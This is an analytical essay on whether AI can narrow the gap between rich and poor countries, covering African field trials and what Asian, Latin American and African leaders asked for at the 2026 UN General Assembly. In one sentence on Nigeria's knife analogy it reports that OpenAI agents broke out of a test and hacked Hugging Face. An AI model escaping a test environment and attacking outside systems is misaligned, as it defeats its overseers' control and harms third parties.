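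Dependence on foreign suppliers is harder to measure. A hospital that builds its records and diagnoses around one company's model can find it expensive to switch. The company may then raise its prices or change the product, and its government may restrict exports. The American delay to Fable 5 showed that a foreign government can hold up access to a model. The World Bank advises buying from suppliers in several countries and insisting that their systems work together. This is sensible, but it requires skilled procurement staff, who are also scarce.

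### How AI could narrow it

AI is most useful where expertise is scarce, and poor countries are short of almost every kind of expert. A London hospital that buys software to read scans already has radiologists, but a rural clinic may have none, so even a mediocre tool could be a large improvement there. The same applies to a farmer who has never met an agricultural adviser, and to a teacher with no one to help plan lessons.

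The tools can also be cheap. Between 2022 and 2024, the price of output as good as the first ChatGPT's fell by more than 99%. Over the same period, the smallest model of about that quality shrank from 540 billion parameters (the numbers that store what a model has learned) to 3.8 billion, small enough to run offline on a phone or laptop. But small models are less capable and fail more often in unfamiliar conditions. A tool that screened for diabetic eye disease rejected more than a fifth of the images nurses took because the clinics' lighting differed from that in its training images.

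Open-weight models reduce dependence on suppliers. Their developers publish the parameters, so anyone can download the model, adapt it and run it on their own machines. Latin America's Latam-GPT, for instance, is adapted from an open Meta model. A health ministry that runs such a model itself pays no fee per use and can keep its patients' data in the country. A foreign company cannot easily take back a model the ministry has already downloaded.

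But countries that rely on open models depend on others to keep releasing them. The share of notable new models that are open has fallen steadily since 2020, according to the World Bank. These countries also need chips and electricity to run large models.

Some developing countries can also gain by selling to the AI industry. Developing countries account for about half of the world's exports of products used to build AI systems, led by China, Mexico, Malaysia, Vietnam and Thailand. These sales could help the exporters catch up with rich countries and pull further ahead of poorer ones such as Chad and Malawi.

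### What have field studies found?

Some of the best evidence comes from health care in Kenya. Korom and colleagues (2025), cited by Schindler and colleagues, studied nearly 40,000 patient visits and found that clinicians with AI decision support made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. But errors are only a proxy for whether patients got better.

PROMPTS, a chatbot that answers new and expectant mothers' questions in Swahili, runs on an adapted open model. It works by text message, so users do not need a smartphone. In a randomised trial across 40 Kenyan health facilities, women with access to it learned more and sought care more often than women without it, according to the World Bank. More than three million people have since enrolled.

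In a randomised trial in Ghana, pupils used Rori, an AI mathematics tutor that works by text message, for two half-hour sessions a week over eight months. Their scores rose by the equivalent of about a year of learning, at a cost of around $5 per pupil. In Nigerian secondary schools, a six-week programme of chatbot tutoring reportedly produced gains worth roughly two years of schooling.

These conversions into years probably make the gains sound larger than they are. If pupils normally learn very little in a year, a modest improvement in test scores will equal a lot of schooling. In Sub-Saharan Africa, 89% of ten-year-olds cannot read and understand a simple text, so an ordinary school year is a low standard for comparison. Even so, $5 is very little money for a measurable gain.

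Touza and colleagues (2025), also cited in the IMF paper, found that farmers who used an AI advice service delivered by text message had 16.6% higher crop yields and 23% higher farm income over one season than similar farmers. The researchers did not assign the service at random, so the users may have been more ambitious or better informed to begin with. One season is also a short test, because almost any advice can appear to work in a year of good rain.

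An AI adviser for small businesses in Kenya helped owners whose businesses were already doing well and hurt those whose businesses were doing badly. The more successful owners asked for specific advice and chose well from the answers, while the others tended to follow generic suggestions that did not suit them. If this pattern is common, cheap access to AI could increase inequality within a country even as the average business improves.

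Good studies are still rare. The World Bank reports that only 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care. The trials support a modest version of the Bank's original claim, that AI can quickly bring some expert help to people who had none, at low cost. They do not show that AI can deliver a century's worth of such services in ten years, and they provide almost no evidence about national income. The evidence on adoption and investment suggests that the income gap between countries will widen unless policies change.

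### Would a say in the rules help?

A seat in AI negotiations would do little about the largest causes of the gap. The poorest countries are short of money for electricity, internet connections and schools. World Bank economists concluded in June that these countries would enter the AI boom burdened by debt and weak investment, according to Axios' *Poorest countries aren't set up to benefit from AI productivity* (2026). International talks could produce funding as well as rules, but influence over AI safety rules would not by itself bring electricity to clinics.

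Governments can also make many of the useful decisions at home without outside approval, such as choosing which AI tools to buy, publishing their data in local languages and requiring their suppliers' systems to work together. A government will struggle to use a say in global AI rules if it has not decided what it wants from AI at home. As of mid-2026, more than 80 countries had published a national AI strategy, but of the 25 low-income countries, only Rwanda had.

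Rules could do more to reduce dependence and change where profits go. States could, for example, agree on when a government may cut off another country's access to models or chips, or require companies to let customers move their data to a competitor. They could also make developers test models in more languages and share the right to tax digital profits more evenly, though the tax changes would probably be decided in tax negotiations. A small country acting alone has little hope of winning such terms from a large AI company, so bargaining as a group makes sense. But the United States and China would have to accept limits on their own companies and export policies.

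Even then, the benefits would be uneven. Kenya, Rwanda and South Africa have relatively strong digital sectors and could make use of better access to chips and models almost immediately. In a country where most people have no electricity, the same agreement would change very little until more of them had it.

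## What did leaders from Asia, Latin America and the Caribbean ask for?

Leaders from Asia, Latin America and the Caribbean meant several different things when they asked for a bigger say over AI. In the general debate, Türkiye's president wanted a treaty, Bangladesh's prime minister wanted affordable technology, and India's foreign minister defended each country's right to choose its own approach. President Javier Milei of Argentina argued against any regulation of AI in advance. A government could meet some of these demands alone, but others would need the consent of many countries or of a few American companies.

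*What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) quotes eleven governments from outside the West and China. Only two, Argentina and Barbados, are in Latin America or the Caribbean, and none is in the Pacific. It also does not quote Mexico, Colombia, Indonesia, Viet Nam or the Philippines. Eleven is a small share of the 128 delegations in Khalilur Rahman's count, or of the 135 leaders UN News later reported for the whole of high-level week (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026). The quotations can therefore show what kinds of demand leaders made, but not how many governments shared each one.

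Two of the most active countries fit the label "developing" only loosely. The World Bank classes Barbados as high-income, and Türkiye belongs to the OECD.

The table sorts seven speeches by their main demand.

| Country and speaker | Main demand | Who would have to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Barbados: Mia Mottley, prime minister | Rules that every state has had a chance to shape | An Assembly majority to open talks, and the leading AI powers for the results to reach their companies |
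| Türkiye: Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, president | An international convention on AI | The same, and then each country that ratifies |
| Brazil: Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, president | Regulation of large technology companies | Brazil's own Congress at home, and the companies' home governments elsewhere |
| Bangladesh: Tarique Rahman, prime minister | Technology transfer, skills and affordable access | Donors and the companies that own the technology |
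| Malaysia: Mohamad Haji Hasan, foreign minister | A part in innovation, and fairer sharing of data-centre costs | Investors, and ideally neighbouring countries |
| India: S. Jaishankar, foreign minister | Freedom to build its own models and choose its own strategy | Nobody in law, but chip suppliers in practice |
| Argentina: Javier Milei, president | No regulation in advance | Argentina's own Congress |

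### Helping to write the rules

Mottley made the broadest claim. She said on 24 September that AI will affect every state and therefore needs "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". This demand concerns procedure and leaves open what the rules should contain. A state could have that opportunity and still not get the rules it wanted.

According to a United Nations summary of the 2023 debate, she called for a regulatory framework to make sure that people used AI righteously, and said that many others were not focusing on the subject. By 2026 many governments were working on rules, and her emphasis had shifted to who was writing them.

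The Global Dialogue already gives every state a chance to talk. To meet Mottley's demand, the Assembly would have to let that forum, or a new one, draft a text. A majority of members could vote for this even if the United States and China objected. Small states such as Barbados, which has fewer than 300,000 people, would still need money and staff to take part properly.

Technical standards might give developing countries a quicker way to influence AI rules. These documents set out in detail how to do things such as test an AI system or manage its risks, and companies often follow them even where no law requires it. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, publishes several on AI. A full member can sign up to comment and vote on drafts in ISO's AI committee without a treaty or an invitation. But it has to pay membership fees and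 find experts who can follow the committee's work for years, which is hard for a country with few AI specialists.

Barbados followed up the speech by offering to host the Scientific Panel's second in-person meeting in November and co-hosting a summit on AI safety with the UN the same month.

On 22 September, Erdoğan called a common international legal framework for AI "long overdue" and urged countries to move faster towards a UN convention. The Assembly had not opened negotiations on one, although his Turkish wording, in Haberler's *Cumhurbaşkanı Erdoğan'dan BM Genel Kurulu'nda yapay zeka çağrısı* (2026), was about speeding up the work of preparing it, which makes it sound as though drafting had begun. Two months later, the Secretary-General was still asking governments to begin discussing a framework for AI risks, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*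 (2026).

Türkiye belongs to the Council of Europe, so it can already join its AI treaty, but Erdoğan was asking for something with much wider membership. A year earlier, according to Digital Watch, Türkiye had instead emphasised closing gaps in AI capacity so that all countries could use, design and develop the technology.

To create a UN convention, the Assembly would first vote to set up a committee, which would negotiate a text over several sessions. The Assembly would then adopt the text, and each country would decide whether to sign and ratify it. Getting from the first vote to an adopted text could take about five years, judging by the UN's convention on cybercrime. The Assembly voted to start work on that convention in December 2019, over the objections of the United States and the EU, and adopted it in December 2024. That is a long time in AI, given that ChatGPT did not exist five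 years before Erdoğan's speech.

A majority can start and even finish this process, but if the United States and China did not ratify the convention, it would not cover most of the companies that build frontier models. It could still govern how members' police forces, hospitals and welfare offices use AI. That would be worth having, but it is much less than "a common international legal framework" suggests.

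Lula told the Assembly that failing to regulate big technology firms and AI would be "an unforgivable historical omission", China Daily reported. He also accused a handful of these firms of bypassing the UN and its Scientific Panel. It is hard to know what a government could do about that, since a company doesn't need the Panel's approval to release a model. Perhaps Lula wanted companies to share more evidence with the Panel's experts.

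Brazil can do much more about regulation, even without the UN. It has more than 200 million people, and companies that want to sell to them have to obey Brazilian law. Brazil could, for example, require firms to test products in Portuguese or make them liable for harm to Brazilian users. But it has no authority over how an American company trains a model in Texas. Lula would need the US government's help with that, and Trump had rejected international control of AI in the same day's debate.

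### Getting hold of the technology

Tarique Rahman, Bangladesh's prime minister, said on 24 September that he did not want today's digital divide to become an AI divide. He called for technology transfer, skills development and affordable access to modern technologies for developing countries.

Skills are probably the easiest part, because governments, universities and donors can pay for training without taking anything away from the leading companies. Affordable access is harder because private companies set most of the prices. They could offer cheaper plans in poor countries, or donors could buy computing time for researchers there.

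Technology transfer usually means supplying a product along with the knowledge and legal rights a country needs to make or adapt it. In AI this could include licences, training methods, model parameters and engineers who can teach others to use them. Companies treat much of this as their most valuable property, and the US government also controls exports of advanced chips. Since 1995 a World Trade Organization agreement has required rich members to give their companies incentives to transfer technology to the least developed countries, but those countries have complained for years that it has achieved little.

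The Global Dialogue can discuss these requests. A United Nations outline for its session on divides in AI covers capacity-building, high-performance computing and related skills, open-source software, open data and open models. But the Dialogue has no fund of its own and cannot order a company to license anything.

One offer came from South Korea, a rich country that was poor within living memory. President Lee Jae Myung proposed a "Global AI Universal Basic Society", in which AI would improve people's health care, social security, work, housing and cultural life. He also promised a global AI hub that would bring together international organisations, development banks, companies and universities. South Korea can start such a project without anyone's vote, so Bangladesh might get help this way years before it got a treaty. But the donor usually decides what to offer and to whom, so a country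 can gain access to AI this way without gaining any say over it.

Malaysia has more to bargain with, because technology companies already want to build data centres there. Its foreign minister, Mohamad Haji Hasan, said that the Global South could not simply host them while people elsewhere made the decisions about AI. Developing countries should be "partners in innovation, not merely customers and markets", according to IANS's *India backs sovereign AI models at UN* (2026). He also objected to developing countries supplying the water, energy and land while the main economic gains go abroad.

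His worry is reasonable. A data centre can use as much electricity as a small city, but it employs relatively few people once it is running. If the owner also gets a long tax holiday, the host country may gain little besides construction work and some rent.

Malaysia can ask for better terms without the UN's help because it controls the land, the permits and much of the electricity supply. It could make a developer pay for new power plants, use recycled water or set aside computing time for local universities. If the terms were too demanding, though, the developer might build in Thailand or Indonesia instead. A common set of minimum terms for Southeast Asia would reduce that risk. The region's main organisation, ASEAN, has 11 members, so agreeing on terms there would be a much smaller negotiation than a global one. But the members compete for the same investment, and each would be tempted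 to offer easier terms.

### India's right to choose

Jaishankar spoke on 26 September in place of Modi. He defended "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem", which he said included developing its own models and deciding how to use them in line with national goals. IANS's *Jaishankar backs national control over AI at UN* (2026) summarised his position as being that countries should not have to follow a single path. He linked this to a wider argument that the order of 1945 was giving way to a world with several centres of power.

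The right that Jaishankar described could mean that no treaty should dictate what kind of AI a country builds. It could also mean that no foreign government should stop a country from building AI, for instance by refusing to sell it chips. The first meaning is a reason to be wary of global rules, but the second might require them, because other countries, above all the United States, would have to accept a rule against cutting off supplies.

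India already has the legal freedom it claims, since no treaty prevents it from training a model. But it depends on foreign companies for the best chips, and it needs a great deal of money, electricity and engineering talent to use them well. India can plausibly find these, at least for models that are good enough for most purposes. Barbados would struggle to find them, even with the same legal right, and would have to pool its efforts with other countries or adapt someone else's model.

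Jaishankar said that AI would be "very much part" of India's partnerships with the Global South. That week he also chaired a meeting of like-minded developing countries and told them that AI must not create new divides, according to Hindustan Times' *AI must not create new divides, Jaishankar tells Global South* (2026). He told the Assembly that misuse of AI was sharpening bias and eroding mutual respect, and he seems to have wanted national governments to take the lead in dealing with this.

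### Milei's case against regulating in advance

Milei, by contrast, told the Assembly on 23 September that government control over AI innovation gives some people "the power to limit what everyone else can create". He said Argentina would commit to no preemptive regulation, limited liability for companies operating with AI agents, and tax incentives. The English wording comes from a machine transcript and may be slightly off, but CNN Chile's *Milei promete ante la ONU poca regulación y beneficios fiscales* (2026), a report from the Spanish news agency EFE, describes the same three promises. Política Argentina's *Milei desafió las regulaciones sobre IA* (2026) reports that he also said prudence does not mean fear.

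This view has considerable merit, especially for a developing country. A regulator who writes rules before a product exists has to guess which uses will be harmful. If the regulator wrongly restricts a use, the country loses its benefits without ever seeing them, and those benefits could be large where doctors and teachers are scarce. Strict rules may also entrench the companies that Lula complained about, because OpenAI can afford a department of lawyers to deal with a complicated law and a start-up in Córdoba cannot.

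Milei also made a commercial argument, saying that Argentina had the critical minerals, energy and talent to compete at every stage of the AI supply chain. He wanted it to be the most competitive place in the world to develop AI. Argentina cannot outspend the United States on data centres, and lighter laws and lower taxes are among the few advantages it can create quickly.

Milei needs Argentina's Congress for much of this, but he doesn't need anyone abroad. His speech overlapped with two debates at home, according to Perfil's *Milei cuestionó los controles a la IA* (2026). One was about the "Súper RIGI", an enlarged version of the country's incentive scheme for big investments. The other was about a bill on automated companies, which EFE described as non-human corporations.

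Limited liability is the most questionable of the promises. In an ordinary limited company, the owners can lose their investment but do not have to pay the company's debts. People accept this partly because directors and employees can still be held responsible for what they do. A company run largely by AI agents might have almost no staff or assets. If its agents defrauded a pensioner in Peru, she might have nobody to sue and no way to recover her money. The risk would depend heavily on the details, and a law could address it by requiring such companies to carry insurance.

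The pensioner would also have had no vote in Argentina. Milei presented his policy as a national choice, but other countries could bear some of the risk because AI agents work across borders. Developing countries make the same complaint about the United States.

His objection to letting "some people" limit everyone else applies to companies as well as governments. Hasan pointed out that a small number of private actors now have considerable influence over how billions of people communicate, work and receive information. If governments were kept out of AI, those companies would keep most of that power, at least in the short run.

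### Where the demands conflict

The sharpest conflict is between Erdoğan's binding convention and the national freedom to choose that Jaishankar defended. Suppose the convention required independent testing of powerful models before release. If India joined and one of its models failed, the government would have to hold the model back even if it served India's goals and priorities.

Negotiators could soften this in at least two ways. They could agree on goals and let each country choose its methods, as the Council of Europe's treaty partly does for private companies. That would make the treaty easier to join but weaker. Or they could apply the strict duties only to the most capable models. Almost no developing country builds these today, so most would keep nearly all their freedom. India might still refuse, because it may want to build such models later.

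Milei's offer also makes it harder for Hasan to bargain. If Malaysia asks a company to pay for water and power while Argentina offers it tax breaks and few rules, the company can use one country's offer to get better terms from the other. Companies could easily gain the most from this competition. Some data centres have to be near their users, which limits the effect, but companies can train models almost anywhere with cheap electricity.

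Access and regulation can also conflict. A government that relies on a foreign company's discounts may hesitate to fine it. Pakistan's foreign minister raised a related worry, that slowing frontier AI could let a few countries or companies control access to it.

Other demands fit together well. Indian models could give Bangladesh a cheaper supplier and one less reason to depend on American firms. Mottley's demand is compatible with almost all the others, because even a government that dislikes regulation has a strong interest in being present when others write it. India and Argentina could both use a seat in treaty talks to keep the rules light.

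Barbados, Brazil and India did sign one text together, the Partners for Multilateralism Declaration, along with the EU, Kenya, Australia and Canada. Jahangir and Hendrix list it among the initiatives and commitments in their round-up of the week, but they describe it as a declaration on multilateralism and UN reform that is "not specifically an AI governance initiative". Signing it therefore does not commit a country to an AI treaty, to sharing technology or to regulating companies.

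UN reform could still affect who has a say over AI. Brazil and India have long sought permanent seats on the Security Council, where they could vote on binding decisions about AI as well as wars. Barbados would gain much less, since no serious reform plan gives a permanent seat to a country of its size.

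## What did African leaders ask for?

African leaders made many of the same requests as Mia Mottley of Barbados and Tarique Rahman of Bangladesh, but they tied AI more closely to two older grievances. Africa exports metals and buys back the products that other countries make from them, and it has no permanent seat on the Security Council. Several African governments saw AI as a new case of the same problem.

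Jahangir and Hendrix provide the best collection of statements, but they quote only three African governments, those of the Democratic Republic of Congo (DR Congo), Nigeria and South Africa. These countries have roughly a quarter of Africa's people. The collection leaves out many others, including Kenya, Ghana, Rwanda, Egypt and Ethiopia.

### Two speeches from DR Congo

Judith Suminwa Tuluka, DR Congo's prime minister, told the general debate that "the digital divide cannot become an intelligence divide". She said AI governance could not belong only to a few powers or companies, according to allAfrica's *À l'ONU, le continent réclame davantage de poids dans l'ordre mondial* (2026), a UN News report. She wanted developing countries to help write the rules as well as get access to the technology. Jahangir and Hendrix add that she backed the Global Dialogue and a proposed capacity-building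 fund.

These requests are modest, because the Dialogue already exists and a fund needs donors but no treaty. They also suit her country, where only about a fifth of Congolese people have electricity. Money for skills and infrastructure could help them sooner than a convention on frontier models.

DR Congo's foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, told the Security Council's meeting on AI that developing countries cannot be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere". Dunya News reports that she also objected to their simply receiving standards they had not properly helped to create, and warned against repeating the economic imbalances of earlier decades. DR Congo holds one of the Council's elected seats for 2026 and 2027, according to Prensa Latina's *DRC promotes agenda as a UNSC member* (2025).

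To see why Suminwa's point about standards matters, suppose a medical AI system counts as safe under an international standard if it passes certain tests, and those tests use scans from European hospitals and questions in English. A clinic in Kinshasa could buy a certified system that works badly for its patients, and the certificate would make the problem harder to notice. Congolese experts on the drafting committee might have asked for different tests, but DR Congo would first need the training she requested.

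The Democratic Republic of the Congo has asked for much stronger rules on weapons. In a 2025 disarmament statement, it urged states to negotiate a legally binding instrument, citing military AI and lethal autonomous weapons as threats to international security. The Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel cover only non-military AI, so neither can address this request.

### Nigeria rejects "paranoia"

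Nigeria's Vice-President Kashim Shettima, reading President Bola Tinubu's statement on 24 September, was much less worried. "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia," he said. He accepted that people could use AI to wage war, but said it could also transform health care, education, farming and government. He compared it to a knife, which can kill in an attacker's hand and save a life in a surgeon's, according to NigerianEye's *AI safety, climate finance, UNSC seat… key takeaways from Nigeria’s UNGA address* (2026).

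The comparison to a knife works well for many ordinary uses of AI. The same translation software can help a nurse understand a patient or help a fraudster write to a pensioner, and banning it would be a poor way to stop the fraud. The comparison works less well for frontier models, because a knife does nothing unless someone picks it up. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July had broken out of a test, and good judgement by users in Lagos would not have prevented the attack.

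Shettima's refusal to be governed by fear is compatible with having rules, though it sounds a little like Milei's promise not to regulate AI in advance. Nigeria signed the Bletchley declaration on frontier risks in 2023, and its officials still want a role in AI governance. The same week Shettima spoke, Kashifu Inuwa, who heads Nigeria's information technology agency, urged world leaders to take a more inclusive approach to AI, according to *UNGA 81* (2026), a report in the Nigerian newspaper Vanguard. He said new technologies should expand what people can do without deepening inequality.

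Nigeria's firmest institutional demand was for more African seats on the Security Council. In its address, which Oduah (2026) reproduced for Vanguard in *Full Text*, Nigeria called for at least two permanent seats for Africa, with a veto for as long as the veto exists, and for Africa's elected seats to rise from three to five. This has been the African Union's position since 2005.

Permanent seats would affect AI only indirectly. An African state with a veto could block a Council decision that restricted its access to AI, for example, but the American and Chinese vetoes would remain.

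### Kenya, Ghana and the French-speaking states

President William Ruto of Kenya's interests for his trip to the General Assembly included AI, along with energy, infrastructure, manufacturing, health and agriculture, according to allAfrica's *Ruto Takes Kenya's Agenda to Unga 81* (2026). But coverage of his speech focused mainly on the Security Council and international finance. allAfrica's *Equality 'Ends At the Doors of the Security Council'* (2026), another UN News report, quotes his criticism of a financial system "built for another age". allAfrica's *Ruto Warns UN Double Standards Are Eroding Trust in Global Order* (2026) leads with his complaint that states apply international law inconsistently.

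Kenya probably has more influence over AI than most African countries, partly because it was invited to the Bletchley summit and the G7. Workers in Nairobi, some paid less than $2 an hour, have also labelled violent and abusive text so that OpenAI could train its systems to recognise it. Kenya's government could set minimum pay and conditions for this work without waiting for the UN, but companies could then move it to a cheaper country.

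Ghana's president, John Dramani Mahama, asked for equal partnership rather than charity for Africa, according to Graphic Online's *Africa needs partnership, not charity* (2026). He also warned that the continent would not be the arena for a new scramble. APO Group's *#PresidentMahamaUNGA81* (2026) shows that Ghana's presidency listed AI, trade and the country's economic recovery among the subjects he discussed with other leaders that week. Partnership would presumably give Ghana a say in what a foreign AI project built and a share of the profits.

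Several French-speaking governments made similar arguments about mining and security. allAfrica reports that Guinea's president, Mamadi Doumbouya, criticised systems of government "imported without adaptation" and asked for partnerships that both sides design. His complaint is much like Kayikwamba Wagner's about standards. But these governments disagree on where to pursue such partnerships. Senegal wants to work through the African Union, the UN and the West African bloc ECOWAS. Mali and Niger now cooperate first through a confederation with Burkina Faso, and with partners they choose themselves. Mali's foreign minister said his country did not have to take orders about its choice of partners.

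That split could affect AI policy. If Senegal wanted a common African position and Mali preferred its own deal with a Chinese or Russian supplier, the African Union could not overrule Mali.

### What had changed since 2025?

African states were already asking for a role in AI governance a year earlier. On the first day of the 2025 debate, Mozambique said that Africa must play an active part in defining international standards, and warned about AI's effects on dignity, justice and work. Morocco said that failing to take advantage of AI would waste economic opportunities. Angola wanted the countries that had gained most from past industrial growth to support others with technology and finance. These summaries come from Digital Watch's *Digital on Day 1 of UNGA80*, which combines human and AI work, so the wording may not be the speakers' own.

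Malawi, which called for a global framework later in the same debate, was also optimistic that AI would make its citizens more productive, according to Digital Watch's *Digital on Day 6 of UNGA80*. By the time Nigeria expressed its enthusiasm in 2026, African governments had been combining hope about AI with worry about exclusion for at least a year, in proportions that varied by country.

The clearest change is in how DR Congo spoke about its minerals. In 2025 it asked for rules on strategic minerals that respected economic sovereignty and people's well-being, which Digital Watch listed separately from the remarks on AI. In 2026 Suminwa connected cobalt and other critical minerals to AI infrastructure. South Africa made a similar connection, according to ABC Color's *Sudáfrica reclama para África un papel en la gestión de minerales críticos* (2026).

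### Can minerals buy influence over AI?

The argument is that companies cannot build AI hardware without African metals, so African governments should get something in return, such as factories, technology or a say in the rules. allAfrica's *81e Assemblée générale de l'ONU, New York* (2026) reports that Suminwa described DR Congo as the world's leading cobalt producer and a major copper power. Both descriptions are accurate.

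Chips are mostly silicon, but they and the data centres that house them also contain many metals. The table uses US Geological Survey estimates to give approximate shares of world mine production in 2024, except for gallium, which producers extract while refining other metals.

| Metal | Some uses in chips and data centres | Main producers |
|---|---|---|
| Cobalt | Thin layers around the wiring in advanced chips, some backup batteries | DR Congo, about 75% |
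| Tantalum | Capacitors, which help keep the electricity supply to a chip steady | DR Congo and Rwanda, nearly 60% together |
| Copper | Power cables, transformers, cooling equipment and chip wiring | Chile, about 23%; DR Congo, about 14% |
| Platinum | Magnetic coatings in hard disks | South Africa, about 70% |
| Gallium | Power electronics and some specialised chips | China, about 99% |

DR Congo produces three-quarters of the world's cobalt and can cause serious trouble by withholding it. Opening a new mine elsewhere often takes more than ten years, so buyers have to pay more, use less or negotiate. In February 2025, DR Congo stopped all cobalt exports because prices had fallen to their lowest level in years. In October it replaced the ban with quotas, which for 2026 and 2027 allow less than half of what it exported in 2024. The price had more than doubled by the end of 2025.

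That is good evidence that DR Congo can raise the price of cobalt. Using cobalt to gain a say over AI would be much harder, mainly because the AI industry needs so little of it. Most cobalt goes into batteries for cars, phones and laptops, or into alloys for products such as jet engines. A Congolese embargo would hurt carmakers long before it hurt OpenAI, because a chipmaker could outbid a car company for the tiny amounts it uses and barely notice the cost. Data centres can also use backup batteries that contain no cobalt.

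Cutting cobalt exports would also put pressure on China rather than the United States. China refines roughly three-quarters of the world's cobalt, so its refineries would run short first. Chinese companies also own all or part of most of DR Congo's large cobalt mines. The Chinese government might offer something to get supplies moving again, but that would not change American policy on AI. China's position in gallium is much stronger than DR Congo's in cobalt because China does the refining itself, and no other country can quickly replace it.

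The threat weakens over time as buyers turn to substitutes and other suppliers. Around half of the batteries in new electric cars now use iron and phosphate instead of cobalt and nickel, partly because cobalt was expensive and its supply uncertain. Indonesia has become the second-largest cobalt producer. Each time DR Congo restricts exports, it gives buyers another reason to switch. It also loses revenue, though less than it might seem, because most Congolese cobalt is mined with copper, which the mines can keep selling.

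Copper may be the better long-term prospect. Data centres use a lot of it, and it is hard to replace in heavy electrical equipment. But DR Congo would need Chile, Peru and other producers to cooperate, and each would gain by selling more while the others held back.

African producers have trouble cooperating too. Tantalum is the metal DR Congo and Rwanda might most usefully manage together, but they are on opposite sides of the conflict in eastern DR Congo. UN experts have reported that smugglers take Congolese ore into Rwanda, which denies involvement, so some of the production in Rwanda's official figures may come from DR Congo. allAfrica's *'Peace Remains Only a Promise' for Millions in Eastern DR Congo* (2026) reports that Suminwa warned the Assembly about growing demand for "blood-stained minerals", although she was speaking about the rush to cut carbon emissions.

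Governments also make separate deals. In December 2025, DR Congo signed a partnership agreement with the United States that gives American investors an early chance at some mining projects. The agreement may bring in money and help DR Congo rely less on Chinese companies. But a country that has promised part of its minerals to an AI power has less to offer in later talks about AI.

The minerals argument is more convincing as a case for investment. When a company wants a new mine, the government could ask it to help pay for a refinery, a power line that also serves nearby towns, or a university engineering course. This wouldn't give DR Congo any control over frontier models, but it would address the complaint Equatorial Guinea's vice-president made when he asked for help processing resources in Africa. Refineries need a lot of reliable electricity, so even this would be difficult in the poorest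 mining areas.

### What had African governments agreed among themselves?

African states may gain more influence from their votes than from their metals. The 54 states make up 28 per cent of the General Assembly, and if they all voted together they would supply more than half of a simple majority. To use those votes well, they need to know what they want from global AI rules.

They do have a common policy on paper. The African Union (AU), to which every African state belongs, adopted a Continental AI Strategy in July 2024. It has five broad aims:

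- use AI for development, in areas such as farming, health and education
- build up skills, data and computing power
- reduce the risks to people's rights and safety
- encourage investment
- cooperate within Africa and with other regions

The AU planned to carry out the strategy between 2025 and 2030. In the first two years, governments were supposed to write national strategies, set up institutions to oversee AI and seek funding. Progress has been uneven, and by mid-2026 Rwanda was still the only low-income country with a national strategy. Research ICT Africa writes that Africans face several hurdles in carrying out both the AI strategy and the AU's earlier framework on data.

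The strategy is also not binding, so a government can endorse it in Addis Ababa without following it at home. Research ICT Africa would like a binding arrangement that treats the strategy as the region's baseline, but that could take a long time. The AU adopted a convention on cybersecurity and data protection in 2014, but it didn't take effect until 2023, when enough members had ratified it.

In April 2025 Rwanda hosted a summit in Kigali at which most African governments endorsed an Africa Declaration on AI. The declaration proposed a $60 billion Africa AI Fund, combining public, private and philanthropic money, to pay for things like computing infrastructure, research, start-ups and training. The $60 billion was a target, and endorsing the declaration did not commit any government to pay a particular amount.

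Sixty billion dollars is about 27 times the venture capital that Africa received in 2024, so it would be hard to raise. It isn't clear how much money the fund has received. Suminwa's September 2026 request for a UN capacity-building fund suggests that African governments did not expect the Kigali plan to meet their needs by itself. Some of the more definite plans so far are commercial, such as Cassava's plan for Nvidia chips.

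A common position would also have to accommodate disagreements. Shettima wanted less fear and faster use of AI, while Mozambique had emphasized its dangers more. African leaders could probably all support cheaper computing power and tests in African languages, but binding limits on how governments use AI would be much more contentious.

### African doubts about African governments

Some of the sharpest criticism of the official position comes from within Africa. Research ICT Africa supports a larger African role in global talks, but it describes a "documented pattern" of states undermining democratic processes by regulating AI while using it themselves. This is a conflict of interest, since an interior ministry that buys facial-recognition cameras is unlikely to want a strong regulator asking how the police use them.

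Uganda's police used a camera network supplied by the Chinese company Huawei to help find suspects after protests in November 2020. Security forces were trying to suppress support for an opposition candidate at the time. A Ugandan seat at the Global Dialogue would not have protected those protesters, and it might have helped the government resist outside scrutiny, because officials could have presented criticism of its surveillance as interference in national affairs.

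Research ICT Africa wants African countries to build independent oversight institutions at home, as the AU strategy recommends. These institutions would enforce the rules, give people a way to seek redress, and hold governments as well as companies to account. Research ICT Africa argues that without better domestic coordination, Africa will keep suffering the injustices it complains about in global forums. The organisation also wants existing domestic laws and regional frameworks to govern deals on data, minerals, labour and infrastructure, because governments may otherwise accept worse terms under pressure from a large AI power.

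African governments can reasonably reply that the United States, Britain and China also regulate AI while their police and armed forces use it, and nobody suggests excluding them from negotiations for that reason. Regulators need money and people who understand the technology, so weak oversight sometimes results from poverty rather than bad faith. Giving African states a say could also help protect their citizens. If these states helped negotiate a treaty against abusive surveillance and then ratified it, their citizens could hold them to it, though it is unclear whether many of these governments would want such protections.

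## What did South Africa want the General Assembly to commit to?

South Africa's ambassador to the UN wanted the General Assembly to issue a statement committing countries to develop a framework for global AI governance. This request was more specific than most African governments' requests, but South Africa made its case in three different ways. President Cyril Ramaphosa made a detailed proposal to a smaller group on 13 September, an interview with the ambassador appeared on 22 September, and Foreign Minister Ronald Lamola addressed the Assembly on 24 September.

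### Ramaphosa's proposal to BRICS

BRICS is a group of large emerging economies that began with Brazil, Russia, India and China, and has since added South Africa and several others. At its summit in New Delhi, Ramaphosa, in *Statement during session on Shaping the Future for Inclusive Global Growth*, proposed that the group set up an international mechanism for the independent scientific evaluation of AI. SAnews' *SA calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026), from the South African government's news agency, lists four measures that he wanted alongside it:

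- principles to keep AI under meaningful human control
- mandatory reporting of serious incidents
- safeguards that become stronger as AI becomes more capable
- investment in "sovereign AI capacity" for developing countries, which presumably means computing power, models and skills under their own control

Many AI safety researchers in California would support the first three. Ramaphosa cited Dario Amodei of Anthropic in arguing that AI companies should face external checks, audits and government authority, as airlines, drug makers, nuclear plants and banks do. The fourth is more typical of a developing country. He wanted the investment to happen alongside the safety measures, so poorer countries would not have to wait for it.

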